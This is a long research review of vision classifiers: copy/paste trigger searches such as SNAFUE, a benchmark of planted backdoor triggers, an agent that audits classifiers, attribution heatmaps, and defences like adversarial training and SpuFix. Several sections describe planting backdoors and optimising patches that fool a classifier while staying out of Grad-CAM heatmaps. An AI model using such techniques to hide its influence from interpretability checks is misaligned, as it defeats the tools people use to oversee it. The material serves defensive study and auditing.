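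Both methods need a person to look at synthetic images, think of an object and try it. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) presents SNAFUE, a method that automates those steps. It starts with ten synthetic patches, made with the generator, that cause the classifier to label images of a source class as a target class. It then searches 265,457 candidates from existing collections for natural pictures that activate the classifier in similar ways.

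The comparison uses the activations of the last layer before the logits. Each unit $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \sigma_j/\mu_j\big)$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the synthetic patches. A unit that all ten patches activate equally gets full weight, and one that varies widely gets little or none. SNAFUE keeps the 300 natural pictures whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of a synthetic patch. It leaves out any picture for which the classifier ranks the target class among its top ten guesses. Finally it pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

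The method has to process the collection of candidates only once per classifier, so it can cover many pairs of classes. It found successful pictures for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and colleagues knew of, including those with the baseball and the traffic light. In most cases it found objects similar to the ones people had thought of, along with some new ones.

A broader search used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the source and the five classes that a ResNet-18 most confused with it as targets. The pasted picture covered about 15% of the photograph. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the target class, minus the share without the pasted picture. Of the 50,000 natural pictures selected, 3,451, or 6.9%, succeeded at least half the time.

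Even in the control, which used pictures cut from photographs of the target class itself and screened them in the same proportion, only 10.4% succeeded at least half the time. Pictures meant to show something else therefore met that threshold about two thirds as often as pictures of the class.

Some of the triggers are easy to describe:

- A cat on an envelope makes the classifier answer "carton".
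- Young children on a bicycle built for two produce "tricycle".
- Black and white birds can produce "killer whale", and red or orange cars "fiddler crab".

The children probably reflect the training photographs, in which tricycles tend to have children on them. Casper and colleagues think the birds and cars have more to do with how the network represents colour and pattern.

Other results don't reveal a non-target trigger that a person can describe. When the target was "Indian elephant", the filter against pictures of the target class let through African elephants, which hardly count as non-target triggers. For one pair of dog breeds, the selected pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, so nobody could tell which of these mattered. For damselflies and dragonflies, the pictures had no visible theme.

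The method was much weaker on unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "street sign", because people wear clothes and a driving system must not miss a pedestrian. Only one natural picture in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the source photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. The gap in the whale example suggests that a small change is enough when the source and target logits start close together. The gap between a cardigan and "fire engine" is much larger, so the pasted picture has to change the logits far more. Suitable pictures may also exist that the search missed.

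Screening also inflates the reported rates somewhat, because SNAFUE appears to select and score its pictures on the same 50 photographs. Suppose 300 pictures each have a true success rate of 10%. The luckiest would typically succeed on about 12 of the 50 photographs, a measured rate of 24%, but would fall back to 10% on new ones. Luck on this scale can't turn a 10% picture into a 50% one, so most of the strong triggers are probably real, but their reported rates are likely to be somewhat too high. Testing the final ten pictures on new photographs would correct this.

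### Triggers with a known answer

Nobody has a full list of the triggers in an ordinary network, so a search can't show how many it missed. To get around this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in networks and tested whether people could recover them, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Planted triggers are backdoors, which fall outside the definition of non-target triggering, but they are known in advance, so the results can be checked against them.

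Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on altered training data planted 12 triggers in it and lowered its accuracy on clean photographs by 2.9 percentage points. The success rate in the table is how often the finished trigger made the network predict the trigger's target class.

| Kind of trigger | How the training data changed | Triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Picture pasted into 1 in 3,000 images | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
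| Style | 1 in 3,000 images repainted by style transfer | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object | About 1 in 1,500 images relabelled because they contained the object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

The smiley emoji, for example, made the classifier label images as "bullfrog", and a fork made it label them as "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any photograph, and the others worked on only one source class. The green star, for instance, made the classifier label wallets as orangutans.

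Seven existing tools then synthesised images for each target class without seeing the triggers. They included adversarial patches, feature-level adversaries, several kinds of feature visualisation, and TABOR, a method designed to reconstruct backdoor triggers. Casper and colleagues added SNAFUE and a second new tool, which fine-tunes the whole generator to produce many different patches. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people saw its ten best images per trigger and chose the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools.

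People guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool got them to 50% on average. The four best tools were SNAFUE, the two that use feature-level adversaries, and one way of visualising the target class's logit. TABOR and the visualisations closest to the standard method showed no convincing success. Visualising the internal units that contributed most to the target class helped less than visualising its logit. No tool was generally successful on the style triggers. People did best when they saw the images from all the tools together, but the advantage over the best single tool wasn't statistically significant.

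Even a score of 50% would overstate how many people recognised the trigger. If everyone who didn't recognise it guessed at random among the eight options, that score would mean about 43% had recognised it. An auditor of a real network also has no list of options to choose from.

The benchmark may also be too easy because planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between one stimulus and one class. Casper and colleagues warn that finding such a trigger may be much easier than finding a real fault. A naturally learned trigger may share its class with dozens of legitimate features, which can appear in the synthesised images instead. On the other hand, "cicada" has no natural connection with forks, so a person looking at a vague metallic shape has little reason to think of a fork. The benchmark also tested 16 attribution methods, which only had to highlight a patch trigger already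 present in the images. Most did no better than a simple edge detector.

### An agent that tests its own explanations

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to carry out the whole process. SAIA can query an image classifier, find the photographs that score highest for a class, generate new pictures and edit existing ones. It proposes properties that the classifier might rely on, runs experiments, and writes a conclusion such as "the model favours teddy bears in educational settings".

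A second copy of the language model turns the conclusion into two sets of picture descriptions. Both sets include teddy bears, but only one has the educational setting. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent looks for the reason and starts again. In this case, the highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent revised the conclusion. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds, out of a maximum of ten.

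Li and colleagues validated SAIA on 130 models with 18 kinds of known reliance, all built in rather than learned. Each model combines an existing object detector with a second network that checks for a chosen property, such as a beach behind a bird. If the property is missing, a rule reduces the detector's score. If the object is missing, the model gives a low random score, so a beach without a bird can't trigger "bird". The benchmark therefore tests whether SAIA can find properties that a classifier needs, but not whether it can find properties that trigger a classifier on their own.

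The main measure is how well a conclusion predicts whether each of 20 new generated pictures will score high or low. SAIA's conclusions improved over successive rounds and beat three alternatives: a description based only on the highest-scoring photographs, an earlier agent without the self-check, and the best of ten runs of that agent. Some improvement is expected because the measure closely resembles SAIA's test for when to stop. A more independent check compared the conclusions with the true rule. When GPT-4 was the judge and the reliance was strong, SAIA's conclusion was closer in about 60% of comparisons with each alternative, a modest advantage.

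SAIA had more trouble with classifiers that relied on two properties. When a classifier needed both, such as a wooden bench and a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either property was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Many ImageNet classes have several cues that each work alone, so an agent looking for non-target triggers would often face the second, harder case.

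Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two ordinary pretrained models. The agent concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. As predicted, the models' scores were higher when these settings were present. But the test pictures contained a teacher or a pedestrian whether or not the setting was present. To show that a classroom is a non-target trigger for "teacher", the agent would have to generate pictures of empty classrooms and compare their scores with those of pictures that contain teachers. Its existing tools would allow this.

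## Attribution maps tested with patches

Attribution methods estimate how much each image region or internal feature contributed to a network's score. They start from a picture that the network has already classified, whereas a copy/paste attack starts from a guess about which object might trigger a class. The result is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. If a network labels a banana "toaster", the heatmap should show which part of the scene is responsible.

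### Gradients and covering

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of a convolutional layer. Activation times gradient, the linear estimate that Carter and colleagues used for their activation atlas, gives that position's contribution to the logit $z_c$ as

$$\sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM, the most common method for convolutional networks, first averages each channel's gradient over all $N$ positions and then discards negative totals:

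$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The program then enlarges the grid $G^c$ to the size of the picture.

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, one for chrome and one for yellow. The toaster logit is twice the chrome activation minus the yellow activation, averaged over the positions. The gradient is therefore 0.5 for chrome and −0.25 for yellow at every position.

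| Position | Chrome | Yellow | Activation times gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Banana | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Banana and spoon | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third column of results adds up to the logit, 4.5. Grad-CAM puts 92% of its total on the patch.

Occlusion covers one small region of the image at a time and measures how far the score falls, without using gradients. If covering the patch sets both its activations to zero, the logit falls from 4.5 to −1.5, a drop of 6, so all three methods agree about the patch in this example. In a real network they can disagree, because a gradient describes only very small changes, while occlusion measures the effect of a change actually made to the image. However, an image with a region deleted is unlike the training data, as *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes, and Singla and Feizi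 avoided black boxes for the same reason. Casper and colleagues found that only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector on their planted triggers, though they note that it struggles with very small features, large features and sets of features.

### Why patches make a good test

Nobody knows what a correct heatmap looks like for an ordinary photograph. If the map for "hummingbird" marks the feeder, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relies on feeders. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes this problem for birds and their backgrounds, and uses synthetic pictures of geometric shapes instead of photographs.

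When an adversarial patch changes the prediction on a real photograph, the cause must be inside the patch, because the pictures with and without it are identical everywhere else. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists attacks confined to a known region, along with planted backdoor triggers, among the ways to test explanations against a known cause. The patch explains the change in the prediction, but not necessarily the whole score. A kettle elsewhere in the scene may also raise the "toaster" score, so a faithful map should put much of its total attribution on the patch, but not necessarily all of it.

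In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) measured how strongly heatmaps highlight adversarial patches, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They put a 64-by-64-pixel patch in the top-left corner of each image, away from most objects, and optimised it for that image to produce a randomly chosen wrong class. The energy ratio is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the patch. A uniform heatmap would score 8.2%, the patch's share of the image area. Grad-CAM scored 76.26% on VGG19, so it marks ordinary patches well.

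### Using the heatmap to detect attacks

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses attribution maps to detect adversarial patches. It computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and keeps every region above 15% of the maximum. It also identifies other classes that might be in the scene and subtracts their heatmaps to remove real objects from those regions.

SentiNet then pastes the region into 100 clean pictures and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspect class. This is a copy/paste attack in which a program chooses the fragment. A large region could cause errors just by covering what is in the picture, so SentiNet repeats the pasting with random noise in the same shape and records the network's average confidence. An adversarial patch should change the network's answer on many pictures, while the noise should leave its confidence high. The detector learns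 the normal range of these two numbers from clean pictures and flags anything outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

On VGG-16, SentiNet flagged 333 of the 338 pictures (98.5%) in which Brown and colleagues' toaster patch had worked, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean pictures. When a picture contained two patches, the heatmap covered both separately in 97.4% of cases. In video of a printed patch beside a banana, SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the 541 frames with the patch and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the 610 frames without a patch.

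These rates are indirect evidence that Grad-CAM can locate patches, because a cut-out region can make the classifier mislabel other pictures only if it contains enough of the patch. But the digital patches covered about a quarter of the picture, three times the area that Subramanya and colleagues used, which makes them easier to find. SentiNet did worse on a backdoored traffic-sign detector, catching 85.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 13.1% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heatmap. *MISA* (2021) makes a similar criticism and shows an example in which the brightest part of a Grad-CAM map misses most of a backdoor trigger.

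### Patches that stay out of the heatmap

Subramanya and colleagues next asked whether a patch could change the prediction without appearing in the heatmap. They added a second term to the loss:

$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x};\,t) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big(\hat{G}^{t}(\tilde{x}) \odot m\big)_{ij}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the picture with the patch, $t$ is the target class and $\ell_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for the target, scaled to sum to 1, and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The first term decreases as the predicted probability of the wrong label $t$ rises. The second is the energy ratio, weighted by $\lambda$. Grad-CAM is differentiable, so the attacker can lower both terms by following gradients.

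The table compares ordinary patches with these evasive ones. GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines to give better heatmaps.

| Network | Ordinary: target class reached | Ordinary: energy in patch | Evasive: target class reached | Evasive: energy in patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
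| GAIN | 94.34% | 37.90% | 94.70% | 3.2% |

The evasive patches receive no more of the heatmap than they would if it were spread evenly across the image. Someone could still notice an unusually blank corner, so Subramanya and colleagues also optimised patches in the top-left corner to raise the heatmap in the top-right corner. The patch then held 14.99% of the heatmap and the other corner held 7.57%, which looks fairly even, and 83.5% of the patches still produced their target class.

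Chou and colleagues had tried something similar and reached the opposite conclusion. A shorter version of *SentiNet* describes how they made universal patches meant to change the prediction while keeping the heatmap off the patch, and varied the weight on each aim. At the best weighting, only about 10% of attempts both changed the prediction and kept the heatmap off most of the patch. They inferred that a patch must be salient to work.

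Universality doesn't explain the disagreement, because Subramanya and colleagues also made universal patches, one for each of GAIN's 20 classes. Each patch had at most 3.7% of the heatmap's energy, and 19 of the 20 produced their target class in at least 84% of pictures. The fixed position and the small number of classes may have made their task easier. Even so, their result shows that such patches exist, and another search's failure to find them doesn't contradict that.

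### Whether the map is wrong or only open to attack

Subramanya and colleagues argue that the cause of the prediction lies inside the patch, so a heatmap that leaves out the patch doesn't show that cause. A heatmap can leave out the patch in at least three ways, which have different implications for the map's reliability.

A patch can make a classifier predict "toaster" by lowering the logits of other classes. Grad-CAM for "toaster" estimates only what raises the toaster logit, so it would correctly ignore such a patch. Suppression of other classes might partly explain why ordinary patches that only had to cause *some* error held 50.87% of the energy on VGG19, well below the 76.26% for targeted ones. It explains the targeted results poorly, because the patch would have to push the logits of nearly all of the other 999 classes below that of a randomly chosen target. Piland, Sweet and Czajka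 (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, propose a contrastive heatmap based on the model's full decision, which should help with suppression, but they designed it for a different attack, in which the network is trained to produce misleading heatmaps.

Averaging the gradients can also hide a patch. VGG19 has fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so the same activation can matter more in one place than in another. Suppose the chrome gradient in the example is 0.5 at the patch but −0.3 at the other three positions, for an average of −0.1. Activation times gradient still gives the patch 6. Grad-CAM wrongly gives it 0, because its formula multiplies the activation by the average gradient, which yields −1.2, and then sets negative values to 0.

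ResNet-34 averages over positions before computing its logits, so all positions have the same gradient in the last convolutional layer. If the heatmap came from that layer, as is usual, the patch probably worked by changing the features at neighbouring positions, which also receive input from the patch. The heatmap could then correctly show which positions supported the target and still mislead anyone who reads it as a map of pixels.

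Heatmaps can miss a patch even when the attacker isn't trying to fool them. Among the ordinary universal patches on GAIN, the one for "bus" succeeded in 92.6% of pictures while containing 0.0% of the heatmap's energy, and the one for "potted plant" succeeded in 98.7% while containing 1.1%. For a newer and less visible kind of patch, *IAP* (2025) reports that the most highlighted region missed the patch in about 70% of cases. Grad-CAM often highlights a patch, but a heatmap that shows nothing unusual is weak evidence that there is no patch.

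Occlusion was more robust than Grad-CAM to patches optimised to evade Grad-CAM. On GAIN, it put 80.44% of its energy on ordinary patches and 31.59% on the evasive ones, which is still almost four times the patches' share of the image area. An attacker who targeted occlusion directly might reduce that figure further. Using a second attribution method therefore makes evasion harder but does not rule it out.

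Heatmaps can also highlight a cause that isn't there. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports tests on a network that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". Grad-CAM's peak fell on the square in 100% of marked pictures, but also on the empty corner in 92% of clean ones. A simpler saliency map peaked there in 96% of marked pictures and 56% of clean ones. The network's output may have depended on whether the corner contained the square, so the map isn't necessarily wrong about which region the network uses. But someone who saw only the clean pictures would find nothing in the corner to explain the highlight.

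### Randomising the network

Patches test whether a heatmap finds a known cause. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the more basic question of whether the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned about birds, so a heatmap that explains how the trained network recognises a bird should change.

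The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the same map however many layers were randomized, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

With gradient times input, the pixel version of activation times gradient, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture. The product is zero wherever the picture is black, so a white digit on a black background keeps its outline even when multiplied by random numbers.

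In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, but the guided backpropagation and gradient-times-input maps still followed the digit closely enough to look plausible.

Subramanya and colleagues chose Grad-CAM for their attack partly because it had passed these checks. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it marks the right region. A method may also fail because of the images used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed that version. When an image has one object, the method may highlight the same region for a trained network and a random one.

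The result also depends on how one compares the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map barely changed after full randomisation when measured by cosine similarity (0.963), but only 10.9% of its most important patches stayed the same, about what chance would give.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the check on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and some maps again kept part of their structure. It also compared the routes by which each method passes credit back through the network. These routes differed sharply after randomisation even where the maps looked alike, so some information is lost only when the method reduces its calculation to a map.

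### What recent scores reward

*Playing the Network Backward* also shows how much a ranking of methods depends on the score used. One score is the share of attribution inside the object's outline, and another measures how quickly the prediction collapses as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-rated. On ViT-B/16, the paper's own method led on the first score, with 0.711 against 0.644 for AttnLRP, an earlier method for transformers, but AttnLRP led on the second.

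For non-target triggers, the first score can penalize a correct map. A map that correctly marks the feeder in a hummingbird photograph loses points because the feeder is outside the bird's outline. The second score avoids this but has the same problem as occlusion. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that scores based on deleting or blurring pixels often fail to separate real attribution maps from random ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways, so a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

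A single map may also miss a cue that the network uses regularly. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore divides pictures into named segments, such as sky or road, and adds up the attribution for each segment over many pictures. This method found shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures.

### Where, which and why

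*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to the input, to the network's components and to the training data. A heatmap is the first kind, so even a perfect one would show only where the evidence is in the image. If it highlights a toaster patch, it doesn't reveal whether the network responded to the patch's chrome, its colours or a fine pattern that nobody can see.

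Attribution to components helps identify which feature the patch activated. In the example, summing activation times gradient over the four positions gives 7.5 for chrome and −3 for yellow. In a real network the channels have numbers instead of names, so someone still has to find out what channel 212 responds to, with all the difficulties of dataset examples and feature visualisation. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) used this kind of attribution on backdoored networks and found that triggers act through polysemantic units, which also contribute to the target class on clean pictures. This finding does not show whether patches against ordinary networks use such units.

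*Why* the network learned the feature depends on the training data, which neither kind of attribution examines. *Feature salience* (2026) warns against inferring the reason from a heatmap, arguing that heatmaps reflect how salient a feature is rather than how much it helps with the task. In the well-known case it cites, a heatmap marked a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The researchers examined the data separately to establish that the watermark predicted the label.

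*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tries to trace a region of a test picture to the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. In its test, a patch planted in the training pictures makes the network label ships as dogs, and the method should lead back to that patch. An adversarial patch never appears in training, so the method could at most identify the training pictures that taught the network the features the patch exploits.

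## Reducing the responses by training and by editing the network

If a trigger works because of what a network learned, developers can change the training pictures, add patches to the training objective, or edit the trained network. To judge any of these methods, one needs to know how much it reduces accuracy on clean pictures and whether it still works against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence (adaptive attacks).

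### Changing the training pictures

Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet they had repainted in random painting styles. After repainting, the label can still be predicted from the object's outline but not from its surface pattern. To check that repainting removes local cues, they trained a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It reached 70.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted images.

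The cost in clean accuracy depends on the mix of training pictures.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.13% |
| Repainted pictures only | 60.18% |
| Both | 74.59% |
| Both, then ordinary pictures again | 76.72% |

The network with the 81% shape bias is the one in the second row, which lost 16 points of accuracy. The network in the last row lost no accuracy, but its final round of training on ordinary pictures may have brought back some of the texture bias. Training on both sets also made the network more robust to natural damage such as noise, snow and fog, lowering a standard error score over 15 kinds of damage from 76.7 to 69.3.

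Lu and colleagues' "developmental visual diet" alters the training pictures to imitate the development of human sight from birth to adult vision at 25 years. In the version they call balanced, each pass through the training set represents two months of life. Early pictures are blurred and nearly grey, and an algorithm removes any spatial frequency whose strength is below a threshold for the simulated age, to imitate infants' weak sensitivity to contrast.

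On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the most extreme version reached 0.90, within the human range. Most of the increase in shape bias came from the contrast changes. A network trained with only those changes had a shape bias of 0.73, while one trained with only the blur had 0.41. Shuffling the order of the stages gave a lower shape bias.

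Lu and colleagues also attacked the balanced network with small perturbations. At the highest strength they tested, its accuracy under projected gradient descent was 39%, compared with 11% for an ordinary network. Their adversarially trained networks did well against these attacks but worse against random impulse noise, and took 4.6 times as much computing time to train.

### Whether shape bias protects against patches

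Neither set of experiments measures how well adversarial patches work, so the evidence for protection against them is indirect. A network that needs evidence from an object's whole outline might be harder to fool with a small sticker. Heatmaps showed that the network trained on the developmental diet relied on regions spread over the object's shape, while the ordinary network relied more on small areas and background.

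There are good reasons to doubt that a high shape bias protects against patches, though. In a ResNet, a patch exploits how much a single position can add to a class's logit. Feature-norm clipping limits that amount, but a high shape bias doesn't. A patch can also contain shapes. Robustness to natural damage is a poor guide to robustness against patches, because in the matched comparison of a ResNet-50 and a DeiT, the DeiT withstood damaged tiles better but was fooled by an optimised tile about twice as often.

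Shape-bias scores can also be misleading, because two networks can both score as shape-biased and still use quite different features. On IllusionBench, where parts of a scene form a hidden shape, a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures named the shape in only 14.3% of cases, despite the high shape bias that such training produces. A network trained on the most extreme version of the developmental diet named it in 36.2%.

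Greater shape bias may not remove natural triggers either. Repainting a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder changes the feeder's surface but keeps its shape and the label "hummingbird", so a network could still learn to associate the two. Determining whether shape bias reduces responses to patches would require optimising new patches of several sizes against a shape-biased network and an ordinary one with similar clean accuracy.

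### Training against patches

Adversarial training addresses patches directly by putting an attack inside the training loop. In Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),\,y)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $w$ denotes the network's weights, $m$ the patch's position and $\delta$ its pixels. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the patch and position that most increase the loss $L$. The outer update then changes the weights to lower the loss on that patched picture. Because of the second term, the update also lowers the loss on clean pictures, which make up half of each batch.

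The inner search for a universal patch takes thousands of steps, so repeating it for every batch would be impractical. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, instead work in rounds. In each round the network trains for 5,000 steps, and then a search of 10,000 steps finds a patch that fools it. They add each new patch to a collection, and the network then trains on the whole collection. This follows fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves rather than only the latest. Training on the whole collection also makes the network less likely to forget how to resist an old patch while learning to resist a new one.

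The patches were discs whose diameter was 0.4 times the picture's width on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 0.5 times on ImageNet, or roughly 13% and 20% of the area. Pérolat and colleagues tested each network with a patch made against it and not yet used in training, so the attack was adaptive. The network trained on patches resisted them better than an ordinarily trained one on both datasets, but it was slightly less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 pictures. The paper plots the accuracies without giving exact numbers.

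Rao and colleagues do give figures, for smaller pictures and a different attack. They make a new patch for each picture, solely to cause an error. Each patch is 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of a 32-by-32 picture, and must stay off the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it doesn't hide the object. To optimise the position, the program tries moving the patch two pixels in each of four directions after every step and keeps the move that raises the loss most.

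The table shows accuracy for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. In the attacked columns, the attacker knows the weights, optimises the position and makes 33 attempts on each picture.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random-valued patches | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
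| Optimised patches, fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised patches, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Optimised patches, optimised position | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training on random patches barely helped on CIFAR-10, so exposure to partly covered pictures isn't enough by itself. Clean accuracy didn't fall, unlike in most adversarial training against small perturbations. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched pictures differ so much from clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying clean pictures.

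Accuracy under attack depends heavily on how many steps the attacker takes to make a patch. The network trained on patches at random positions was 81.9% accurate against such patches made in 100 steps, but only 42.8% accurate against those made in 1,000. The patches used in its training were made in 25 steps. These results give no sign that accuracy has stopped falling, so an attacker with more time might lower the figures in the table further.

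The position search also makes training slower, because it needs five times as many forward passes through the network. When every method had the same number of passes, skipping the position search and using the passes to improve the patches worked best on CIFAR-10, with 64.3% accuracy under attack. On GTSRB, a faster search that tries one random direction per step did best, with 89.6%.

An attack that only has to cause an error may work by suppressing the true class, so these results aren't direct evidence about non-target triggers. Rao and colleagues also tested universal patches made for one chosen class, which is closer to direct evidence. The error rate was 74.8% on the ordinary network and 9.1% on the one trained with optimised positions. But the pictures are tiny and the patches never cover the centre, so these figures can't be applied to full-size photographs.

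*IPG* (2025) describes a method for generating varied patches and trains models on them using COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. It reports that the retrained models are significantly more robust to the patches used in training and to ordinary objects covering part of the view. It also attacks the retrained model with newly made patches, which is a more informative test because a model can learn to ignore the patches it was trained on but remain vulnerable to others.

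### Whether robustness to small perturbations carries over

Far more networks are trained against small perturbations than against patches, so it would be convenient if the first kind of training also protected against patches. Kimhi and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one with the same patches, placed at random. The table shows how often each patch changed a previously correct label.

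| Patch | Width in pixels | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 | 39% | 36% |
| Electric guitar | 50 | 32% | 24% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 50 | 33% | 21% |
| Plate | 25 | 19% | 11% |
| Electric guitar | 25 | 19% | 9% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 25 | 18% | 10% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the success of the small patches but helped less, and less consistently, with the large ones. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the patches come from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a ready-made set optimised to work across many models, and Kimhi and colleagues didn't make new ones for the adversarially trained network. An attack adapted to that network would probably succeed more often. Some of the label changes in both columns come from the patch covering part of the picture.

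There is little reason to expect training against faint changes to the whole picture to protect fully against patches, because the two attacks change the picture so differently. In the linear example given earlier, a 50-by-50 patch raised a unit's output about six times as much as the faintest change to a whole picture. A network can learn to tolerate the smaller effect and still fail under the larger one. Similarly, Pérolat and colleagues found that standard adversarial training gave no protection against a universal perturbation stronger than those common in such training.

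Adversarial training doesn't remove natural triggers either, even though it seems to reduce superposition. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 came last on Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs show cues without the objects they usually accompany, but this was partly because its own features were used to help choose the photographs.

### Correcting the last layer

Neuhaus and colleagues reduce the effect of such cues without retraining. Their search for spurious cues had already split each class's logit $f_k(x)$ into contributions $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ from different directions in the last layer. Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts the contributions from the directions that a person had marked as spurious, a set called $S_k$:

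$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

Suppose an image of a feeder without a bird produces a logit of 9 for "hummingbird", 6 of which comes from the feeder direction, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 5. The correction lowers the "hummingbird" logit from 9 to 3, so the classifier predicts the rival class instead. If a bird at the feeder adds 7, the correction lowers the logit from 16 to 10, and the classifier still predicts "hummingbird". The formula removes only positive contributions because a negative contribution does not indicate that the cue is present.

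SpuFix also works on networks other than the one used to find the cues, including vision transformers. For each cue, it finds the direction in the new network whose activity varies most closely with the cue's contribution in the original network across the training pictures of the class. This calculation has an exact solution and needs no new labels.

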